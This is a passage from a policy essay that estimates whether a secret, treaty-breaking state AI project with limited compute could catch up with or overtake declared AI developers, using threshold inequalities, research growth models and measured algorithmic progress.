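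One reader of the review objected that espionage and leaks may not speed up as much as research does, which would make it easier to hoard ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that this would favour the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the shrinking of leads. Another reader suggested that military advantage might depend on the number of secret ideas, regardless of how quickly rivals could match them, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be a better model. Time is still the more useful measure for judging a treaty, because a lead measured in time can be compared directly with how long the other parties need to respond.

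The best argument that a small lead could last relies on AI systems doing research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), of the Center for AI Safety, call this an "intelligence recursion" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Peter Wildeford and Delaney had doubted that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when they were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the first country to automate research fully could expand it so much that a gap of months would become too large to close. Their evidence includes Amodei's remark that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Such statements show that companies are planning for a recursion, which is a good reason for governments to prepare, but they are weak evidence that it would work as planned.

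### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim that states would meet any aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage, rather than wait for a decisive lead to appear. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes an escalation ladder from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

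If the claim is correct, the response time in Nitze's test is shorter. A government might need eighteen months to match a rival's new capability but only weeks to disable the data centre that produced it. Most of the cheater's available time would then come before detection.

However, sabotage requires a target. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable because their data centres are so large and hot that states cannot easily put them underground. This is truer of declared developers than of a hidden project. Half a million H100e would draw 415 to 725 megawatts before cooling, based on figures for current Nvidia hardware. That is hard to conceal at one site, but a government could try to divide it among a dozen. Delaney argues that whether deterrence survives for years or gives way to a secret breakout depends on verification.

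Delaney estimates a 25% chance that threats or acts of sabotage delay AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three of his own estimates, which assume the United States is in the lead: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to overpower it, a 60% chance that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. One reason for his doubt is that an open race has no clear line, since a country can enlarge its data centres a little at a time. A treaty limit on undeclared chips would provide a clear line, which would make a threat of sabotage easier to communicate and perhaps to justify.

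The deterrent also fails if the project finishes too quickly. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. At Abecassis's speed, an inspectorate that took six months to find a site would have to find it before the recursion began to be of any use. A hidden project with a small fraction of the leading developers' compute would presumably be slower than either estimate, because both concern leading developers.

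### The relative threshold as an inequality

A single inequality can express both relative thresholds. It is an illustrative simplification made for this comparison, not a formula from the literature:

*H* × *h* ≥ *k* × *F* × *f*

Here *H* is the hidden project's compute and *h* is its algorithmic efficiency. *F* is the compute that the declared developers use for research, and *f* is their efficiency. Compute is measured in H100e, and efficiency is measured relative to methods at a shared starting date, which are set to 1. The multiple *k* is how many times the declared developers' capacity for research and training the project must have. At *k* = 1, it has caught up with them. A decisive lead would normally need a higher *k*, perhaps 3 or 10, sustained for longer than the others take to respond.

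Suppose that a hidden project has 500,000 H100e and the declared developers use 100 million for research, figures that come from the scenario AI 2040. The project then has 1/200 of their compute. Rearranging the inequality gives

*h* / *f* ≥ *k* × *F* / *H* = 200 × *k*.

To match the declared developers, the project needs methods 200 times as efficient as theirs, and for a threefold lead it needs methods 600 times as efficient. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the whole field would take almost five years to achieve a 200-fold improvement.

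Kokotajlo's figure of 30% implies a lower threshold, because a project that does 30% of all research does 0.43 times as much as everyone else combined. If effective compute is a fair measure of research, *k* is 0.43 and the project needs 86 times the declared developers' efficiency. His figure is a guess about a company in an open race, but it suggests that a project might not have to match all its rivals combined.

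The right value of *F* is also debatable. The declared developers' 100 million chips belong to several companies, which repeat much of each other's work if they keep their results secret. If five companies split the chips equally, the hidden project has 1/40 of the compute of any one of them. It could overtake each company long before it matched the group. If the agreement makes the companies share their findings, the full 100 million is the better comparison.

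A government with a hidden project would probably have declared chips too. Suppose 20 million of the 100 million declared chips are on its territory. Once the hidden project has found better methods, the government could openly abandon the agreement, seize those chips and run the new methods on them. It would then have 20.5 million H100e against its rivals' 80 million, so it could match them with methods about four times as efficient as theirs, rather than the 200 times that the hidden project would need alone. Rivals would see the seizure and could respond, but much of the work would already be done. This is the most plausible way for a lead in algorithms to become decisive, because half a million chips would not have to outperform 100 million.

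### The absolute threshold as an inequality

For a dangerous successor, the declared developers' compute drops out of the calculation. The project succeeds if it accumulates enough effective compute before the others act. As an equally rough simplification:

*H* × *q* × *h* × (*D* + *R*) ≥ *T*

One H100e performs *q* operations a year, about 1.25 × 10²² at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. *D* and *R* are the detection and response times from Nitze's test, in years, with *D* counted from the start of the project. *T* is the effective compute needed to train a dangerous successor. *H* is again the hidden compute, and *h* is now the project's average efficiency over the whole period, still measured against the methods of the starting date.

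With 500,000 H100e, the project performs about 6 × 10²⁷ operations a year. That is about twelve times Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run as of September 2025, which was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts its predecessor, Grok 3, at around 4 × 10²⁶. Developers have probably trained larger models since, so the comparison shows the project's scale but not how it would rank in late 2026. The project looks negligible beside 100 million chips, but it could still train a model larger than any whose size was publicly known a year ago.

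The project could not use all its compute to train one model. On Dean's shares for the end of 2027, a project with no customers would use about a quarter of its hardware for training runs, or about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. That is nearly three times the estimate for Grok 4. The inequality therefore gives the minimum time the project would need to succeed.

Nobody knows *T*. If it were 10²⁸, the project would need at least 19 months if its methods did not improve, or 11 months if its efficiency tripled each year. The other parties would have to detect the project and stop it within that time. Doubling the number of chips halves the time if methods do not improve, so the slower a treaty's inspectors are, the smaller the projects they have to look for.

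The table gives each threshold for this example in absolute terms and relative to the frontier. The multiple of 3 for a decisive lead and the 10²⁸ for a dangerous successor are arbitrary values chosen to show the conversion.

| Threshold | Relative to the declared developers | As a fixed amount at the starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up | Equal effective compute | 1.25 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP a year |
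| Decisive lead | Three times their effective compute, for longer than the response time | 3.75 × 10³⁰ effective FLOP a year |
| Dangerous successor | 0.8% of what their research chips do in a year | 10²⁸ effective FLOP in total |

The declared developers could reach the compute figure in the last row in about three days. If a dangerous successor needed only that much compute, the main risk would come from declared data centres, unless the agreement limited what they could train. A hidden project adds to the absolute danger mainly when the agreement keeps everyone else below *T*.

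### Growing and frozen frontiers

The declared developers' rules determine how quickly these conversions go out of date. If their compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as world capacity has since 2022, the absolute amounts needed to catch up and to gain a decisive lead grow at the same rate. The amount needed for a dangerous successor stays at 10²⁸, but the declared developers could reach it in under a day.

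The next table shows the hidden project's effective compute as a percentage of the declared developers' under four sets of rules. In every case, the project has 500,000 H100e and its methods become three times as efficient each year.

| Rules for declared developers | At the start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods both frozen | 0.5% | 1.5% | 13.5% | 122% |
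| Chips frozen, methods improve threefold a year | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chips grow 3.3-fold a year, methods frozen | 0.5% | 0.45% | 0.38% | 0.31% |
| Chips and methods both grow at these rates | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.014% | 0.001% |

If the declared developers' chips and methods are both frozen, the relative threshold stays fixed and the project catches up in just under five years. If the developers improve their methods at the same rate as the project, the gap does not narrow. If they keep adding chips as well as improving their methods, the project soon becomes irrelevant to the balance between states. The project accumulates 10²⁸ effective FLOP in 11 months under all four sets of rules.

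A real freeze would probably slow the hidden project too, because the declared developers would stop producing new methods for it to copy. Whether half a million chips could support a threefold improvement each year without that help depends on how research speed responds to compute. If the project improved only twofold each year, it would need more than seven and a half years to catch up. Because the initial gap is large, a three-year freeze would leave the project with less than a seventh of the declared developers' effective compute even if it improved threefold each year, though its government might by then have methods worth running on seized chips.

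Limits on the models themselves would let the hidden project catch up much sooner. Suppose the agreement forbids training any model with more than 10²⁸ effective FLOP. The declared developers still have 100 million chips but cannot use them to go past that limit. Even with no improvement in its methods, the hidden project can equal the best legal model after as little as 19 months, and then surpass it. Catching up becomes an absolute threshold because the frontier no longer moves.

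The parties could reduce this risk by resuming development once they detected a violation. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US national project could complete a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run by the end of 2027, using about 27 million H100e for 100 days. At the 8-bit precision they assume, 500,000 H100e would need 16 years to do the same amount of computation. Rivals with idle chips and a plan for using them could quickly overtake a hidden project that had only matched the frozen frontier. Catching up would be much harder if the project already had far better methods, and in racing to do so the rivals might train a dangerous successor themselves.

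AI regulation already faces a choice between fixed and moving thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute to identify models that pose "systemic risks". In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first notable model to pass a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030, if the largest training runs continue to grow 4.6-fold a year. With slower or faster growth, the number for 2030 ranges from 61 to 528. These counts leave out models that developers never reveal, such as those of a hidden project.

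Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising them makes sense if the purpose is to monitor the few most advanced developers. But if a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous in itself, the two-hundredth such model is as dangerous as the first, and a higher threshold would exempt it. An agreement on hidden projects would face the same conflict. A limit of 0.5% of declared compute would allow 500,000 hidden H100e in the example, and 1.65 million a year later if declared compute grew 3.3-fold. The larger project would be no closer to catching up with the declared developers, but it could train a dangerous successor in less than a third of the time.

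## What growth models say a small automated project could achieve

To gain a decisive lead in algorithms, a hidden project would have to improve its methods faster than declared developers improve theirs. The earlier example assumed that half a million chips could support a threefold improvement every year. Economists have a standard equation for how research speed depends on people, equipment and past discoveries, and several groups have applied it to automated AI research since 2025. They had leading companies in mind, so applying their results to a small project takes extra arithmetic.

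### The research growth equation

The equation descends from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a version that can be written as

growth rate of *A* = *c* × (*L*^α × *C*^(1−α))^λ ÷ *A*^β.

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is research labour, *C* is experiment compute, and *c* is a constant chosen to match the recent pace of progress. The exponent α sets how much labour matters relative to experiments. λ measures the loss from researchers duplicating some of each other's work when they work at the same time, which means ten researchers achieve less than ten times as much as one. The last exponent, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

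Davidson and Houlden's central values are 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ. With these values, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 23%, and doubling both researchers and experiments speeds it up by 52%. Their *A* covers more than training efficiency, because they count an improvement that makes AI systems cleverer or faster as equivalent to some number of extra copies.

When people do the research, *L* does not rise with *A*, so progress slows unless the field keeps hiring. When AI does the research, better methods allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, so *L* grows in step with *A*, and the growth rate varies as *A*^(αλ−β). If αλ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, without any new chips. This condition is the same as *r* > 1, where *r* = αλ/β is the ratio used in the models.

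Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the condition with an imaginary laboratory that has enough hardware to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If those later doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If the second series continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would prevent this.

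The value of *r* does not depend on the amount of experiment compute, so under this equation a project with 10,000 chips meets the condition for self-acceleration as easily as one with 10 million. The smaller project starts more slowly, and each later doubling takes longer by the same factor.

Efficiency can also rise quickly even when each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and *r* is only 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in just under a year.

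### How large are the returns to research?

Researchers can measure *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done in a field doubles. Eth and Davidson collect Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software. The central estimates are 1.4 for training image-recognition systems (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After adding gains that these figures miss, such as better fine-tuning, Eth and Davidson put *r* for AI software at 1 to 4. They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power was growing throughout the period the data cover. They estimate a 30% to 60% probability that fully automated research would accelerate itself on fixed hardware.

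Davidson and Houlden start from the same 1.4 and adjust it step by step.

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition training | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for methods suited to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
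| Returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is only slightly above 1, and it depends on several rough multipliers. The second step rests on toy experiments and studies of human productivity, and leaving out that step alone would lower the result to about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden allow for anything from 0.4 to 3.6, a range that includes both progress that quickly slows and progress that accelerates dramatically.

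Full automation would also give research a large one-time boost at the start. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that its labour grows 900-fold. Under their equation, software progress would then be 15 times as fast. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden settle on a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy gains by then.

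Combining these assumptions, they estimate about a 60% chance that such a company would make more than three years' worth of AI progress in one year without adding chips, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years' worth. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

Training time could also slow progress, since a new method helps only after someone has trained a model with it. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. A hidden project could do the same, but it would train less capable models than it otherwise might.

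### Can AI workers replace experiments?

A hidden project would have plenty of workers if its AI systems could do research. On Dean's figures for the end of 2027, a project with 500,000 H100e and purpose-built inference chips could run roughly 150,000 copies of these systems. Its speed would therefore depend on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. A company that responds by using 20% more compute per researcher has a σ of 2, while one that uses only 1% more has a σ of 0.1, because it needs researchers and experiments in nearly fixed proportions. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of experiments, but when it is below 1, the number of experiments limits what any number of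 workers can achieve.

The next table shows how much this matters. It gives labour and experiments equal weight at the start, an assumption made only for illustration.

| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour and the same experiments | Research effort with the same labour and 1/200 of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 300 times | 1/3 |
| 1 | 30 times | 1/14 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1/100 |
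| 0 | No change | 1/200 |

Davidson and Houlden's equation assumes that σ is exactly 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) covers the other cases. If σ is above 1, research accelerates itself when λ > β, which is easier to meet than αλ > β. If σ is below 1, research accelerates itself only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as a field matures. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible because human researchers alone would then be enough for an explosion.

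They then tried to measure σ using data from four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period. If companies choose the cheapest mix of the two, the increase in compute per employee shows how easily they can substitute one for the other. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour can replace compute quite well.

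Whitfill and Wu's second specification assumes that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the leading models. Such experiments become more expensive as models grow, even while each operation gets cheaper. The specification therefore replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this reading, labour and frontier experiments are close to perfect complements, and adding AI workers without running more of these experiments would produce little or no extra progress.

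The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second specification, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result "could be badly wrong". The first estimate is also fragile, because σ fell to 0.89, below the critical threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

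Later evidence makes the one-to-three ratio look doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Dean's figures for the same year were 40% of a leading developer's compute for training runs and only 4% for experiments. The figures differ partly because Epoch AI counts any training that did not feed into a released product as experimental. An incorrect ratio would distort Whitfill and Wu's estimates only if the true ratio changed over the decade. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

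If the first estimate is right, a hidden project with many AI workers could make up for much of its shortage of chips. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work on fine-tuning and prompting, which need little compute. They could also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But declared developers can use these techniques too, so the techniques do more to speed up the hidden project than to help it catch up.

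The second estimate is less discouraging for a hidden project that wants to improve only smaller models. A project with 1/200 of a leading developer's compute can run as many experiments as the developer if it scales both its experiments and its final models down by a factor of 200. The harder task is finding methods that work at the frontier's scale, which the project's government would need if it planned to seize declared chips and run the new methods on them.

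An agreement that capped the size of declared models would ease this difficulty by fixing the target, so that every efficiency gain would reduce the compute needed for a test at that level of capability. If the frontier keeps moving, the tests become more demanding as fast as efficiency improves, and they take as much compute as before.

### Evidence from current AI systems

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They multiply three quantities and check whether the product is above 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They set it to 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much a gain in efficiency improves AI capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and get a value of 6.5. The third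 is how much a one-point gain on the index adds to research effort. It must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1.

To see whether AI systems meet that standard, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Anthropic's engineers reported in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% a point. Meeting the standard would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to rise as AI systems take over more of the work, so acceleration that cannot sustain itself today might do so within a few model generations.

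Two other figures in the paper suggest that a project short of experiments would have more trouble meeting the condition. The gain in research effort also equals γ, which measures the value of better AI workers compared with more of them, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running those workers. Older studies put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so that share would have to be at least half for the gain to reach 15%. On Dean's figures for the end of 2027, AI researchers use only 15% of the compute that a company divides between them and experiments. A hidden project could give its AI researchers a larger share, but then it would run even fewer experiments.

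The paper's appendix describes a problem that is particularly serious for small projects. Research by Gundlach and others indicates that progress so far has mostly helped large training runs, whereas most models assume that a better method helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which better methods stop helping once they outrun the available training compute, so capability can never exceed the square of that compute. A project with 1/200 of the frontier's training compute would then have a ceiling 40,000 times lower, however many AI researchers it ran. The appendix also gives an explanation of the pattern that is more favorable to small projects. Developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips every year, and a project with a fixed stock might look for different ones.

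Progress can also stall if AI systems improve only part of the process. Suppose training consists of two steps with equal costs, and AI researchers cut the cost of one to almost nothing. Overall efficiency doubles, then stops rising until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be most useful where results are easy to check, such as in making code run faster, and less useful for designing new kinds of model. A government's hidden project could therefore improve quickly on benchmarks while gaining little of military value.

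The most recent model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), separates two effects of better technology: each chip can do more AI research, and a smaller share of research tasks can be done only by humans. The paper treats tasks as complements, so unfinished human work holds back everything else. The second effect is more valuable for a hidden project with a small staff, because extra copies of an AI cannot help with a task that none of them can do. But the paper deliberately leaves out shortages of experiment and training compute, so it doesn't settle the dispute over σ.

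### A project with 1/200 of the frontier's compute

The 500,000 H100e in the earlier example are 1/200 of the 100 million that the declared developers use for research. Suppose that research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power *a*, where *a* combines the effects of scarce experiments, fewer AI workers and duplicated effort. If both sides have automated their research equally well and start with the same methods, the project's research is initially 200^*a* times slower than the developers'.

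The table shows three values of *a*. Its last two columns apply to an agreement under which people still do the declared developers' research while the hidden project automates its own. The figures in those columns are based on the assumptions that automation would multiply any project's speed by eight, Davidson and Houlden's median, and that human researchers with 100 million chips make methods three times as efficient each year.

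| *a* | Starting speed compared with an equally automated frontier | Years needed for one year of frontier progress | Yearly improvement in the project's methods | Project size needed to keep pace with human-run developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/4 | 4 | 10-fold | 24,000 H100e |
| 0.5 | 1/14 | 14 | 1.9-fold | 1.6 million H100e |
| 1 | 1/200 | 200 | 1.04-fold | 12.5 million H100e |

The lowest value has some support. AI researchers surveyed for AI 2027 estimated that having a tenth of their compute would slow their progress by about 40% on average, according to Davidson and Houlden. That corresponds to an *a* of 0.22. But those researchers were imagining a tenfold cut in which they kept all their colleagues. A hidden project would have 1/200 of the compute, both for experiments and for running AI workers.

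When both inputs shrink together, σ no longer matters, and the equation above makes *a* equal to λ. With λ at 0.6, the project starts 24 times slower. Davidson and Houlden's calculation of the initial speed-up applies the penalty for parallel work only to labour, so *a* is 0.8 and the project starts 69 times slower. On these central values, a hidden project would need 3 to 7 million H100e to keep pace with human-run developers, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of OpenAI at the end of 2025. For *a* to be 1, frontier experiments would have to be the only bottleneck, and researchers could never duplicate one another's work.

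The threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier for half a million chips therefore holds only if *a* is 0.39 or less. The required size also depends heavily on the speed-up from automation. At an *a* of 0.5, a speed-up of 32 instead of 8 would reduce the required size from 1.6 million H100e to about 100,000, and a speed-up of 2 would raise it to 25 million.

A lead in methods could become dangerous soon after the project begins to pull ahead. In the earlier example, a government that seized 20 million declared chips on its territory needed methods about four times as efficient as its rivals'. With an *a* of 0.25, the project in the table would have that advantage after about 13 months. Without the seized chips, it would need more than four years to match all the declared developers. With an *a* of 0.5, it would fall further behind every year. If the declared developers automated their research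 too, it would fall behind at any of the three values of *a*.

Self-acceleration would shorten the times in the table, though probably not by much at first. With *r* at 1.2 and the central values of α and λ, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. Davidson and Houlden assume that software efficiency has recently doubled four times a year. If one year of frontier progress consists of four doublings, the 14 years in the table fall to about 13, or to 11 with *r* at 3.6, the top of their range. The effect would be much larger over dozens of doublings, but in their median case progress starts to slow again once efficiency has risen by a few factors of ten.

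Leaked ideas would help far more. If half of the declared developers' discoveries reached the project, and it made different discoveries of its own, the 14 years would fall to less than two. Leaks would bring the project closer to the frontier but could never put it ahead. Secrecy at declared sites therefore helps keep a hidden project from catching up, but it does much less to stop one that has found a better approach by itself.

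### Parameters from growing companies

All of these estimates come from research that people did while their resources were growing. The image-recognition data used to estimate *r* are based on counts of human authors, who had more computing power every year. The companies Whitfill and Wu studied were adding staff and compute, and much of the variation in their data comes from that growth. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 for companies whose headcount and experiment compute both roughly tripled each year. Nobody has data on a project with a fixed stock of chips, a small staff, thousands of AI workers and no open contact with the rest of the field.

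Such a project would also have no customers to fund its growth. For a company, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in their fullest model, but a hidden project would lack them. Its government could supply money, but buying more chips would increase the chance of detection.

The equations also assume smooth progress. Davidson and Houlden leave out the possibility that very capable AI systems discover a radically different way of building AI, or that current methods stop improving soon after automation. A smooth average may be a reasonable guide for a declared developer with many research programmes, but a small project's chance of a decisive lead may depend on a single discovery that its rivals miss. Growth models don't estimate how likely such a discovery is.

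AI companies could get better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. They also suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost, or asking managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A trial that gave a few teams thousands of AI workers and very little compute would come much closer to measuring *a* for a hidden project than any existing data.

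## What measured progress and developers with little compute show

Nobody has measured how a small automated project performs, but several Chinese companies have trained strong models with about a tenth of the computing power of their American rivals. Researchers have also estimated how quickly the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls. These two kinds of evidence come closest to testing whether a hidden project could catch up with the declared developers.

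### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's 16-chip proposal, separates two kinds of algorithmic progress. One is catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. If one company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later another needs only 10²⁵ FLOP to train an equally good one, catch-up progress that year was tenfold.

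Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods when compute grows at a given rate. It is harder to measure, because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with them. Researchers usually train a range of small models with the old methods and extrapolate to larger amounts of compute.

Catching up has some advantages over going first. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train smaller models on its output (distillation). They also know that the result is possible, which helps them decide where to put their effort, and they may learn the methods behind it. However, extra compute may bring diminishing gains at the frontier, which would make better methods especially valuable there.

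Catch-up progress determines how many chips a hidden project needs to reproduce today's models, and frontier progress helps determine how far the declared developers have advanced by the time it does.

### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the figure most writers quote. It covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and uses models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7-fold a year, which most people round to three.

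Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the value of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since each generation used one set of methods. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 points a year. Dividing this by *k* and undoing the logarithm gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability.

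The estimate is very sensitive to *k*. The Llama 2 models give a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold fall, while the full range runs from no progress to a fiftyfold fall. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 result was so different. When they looked at the models with the best methods for their time instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

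Scher measured catch-up progress more directly. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less compute than any before them. He then fitted a line to these models to estimate how fast the compute needed for that score fell. The median decline across scores was 16-fold a year. The average, weighted by his confidence in each line, was 57-fold, which his title rounds to 60.

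Some of those lines pass through only two or three record-setting models. The yearly fall is twofold at one score level and 30,000-fold at another. Anson Ho, who worked on both of the earlier estimates, describes a more extreme case in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the improvement would be 244-million-fold.

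Scher expected about 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. A commenter who thought his method unreliable still predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. The commenter also suspected, however, that the benchmark scores overstate real progress.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Scher includes gains from post-training and also counts distilled models, whose recorded training compute leaves out the compute used for the larger model they learned from. His critics added that newer models may be tuned to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use.

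Ho's own guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He also takes seriously Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the rate could be as much as nine times lower. Estimates from industry insiders are no more precise. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold a year.

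### The falling cost of today's largest known model

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At 1.25 × 10²² FLOP per H100 per year, a model that needs that much compute today requires 40,000 H100-years, which is 40,000 chips for a year or 160,000 for three months. The table shows how many H100-years an equally capable model would need later.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
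|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13,000 | 4,400 | 1,500 |
| 6-fold | 6,700 | 1,100 | 185 |
| 16-fold | 2,500 | 160 | 10 |

Disagreement about the yearly rate grows into a 150-fold difference after three years. The 16 H100s that the MIRI plan would leave unmonitored could complete the training run in about seven months according to the bottom row, but would need more than 90 years according to the top row.

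A project with 500,000 H100e could already train such a model in about four months using a quarter of its chips. Algorithmic progress matters more for much smaller projects, because it could let them reach capabilities that now require a large data centre.

The table assumes that progress continues at the same rate for three years and that all of it reaches the hidden project. If only half of each year's improvement, measured in doublings, reached the project, sixfold annual progress would become about 2.4-fold, and the requirement after three years would be 2,700 H100-years instead of 185.

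The figures also assume that the chips reach 40% of their theoretical speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 15% to 35% for pre-training by Chinese companies, because the H800, a version of the H100 sold in China, has slower memory and slower connections between chips. If the chips reached only 20%, every number in the table would double.

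### The cost of experiments

A project that has the right methods still has to find out how to make them work. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on final training runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. They already had an estimate for OpenAI. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) disclosed their research computing costs when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

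| Company | Research computing costs | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
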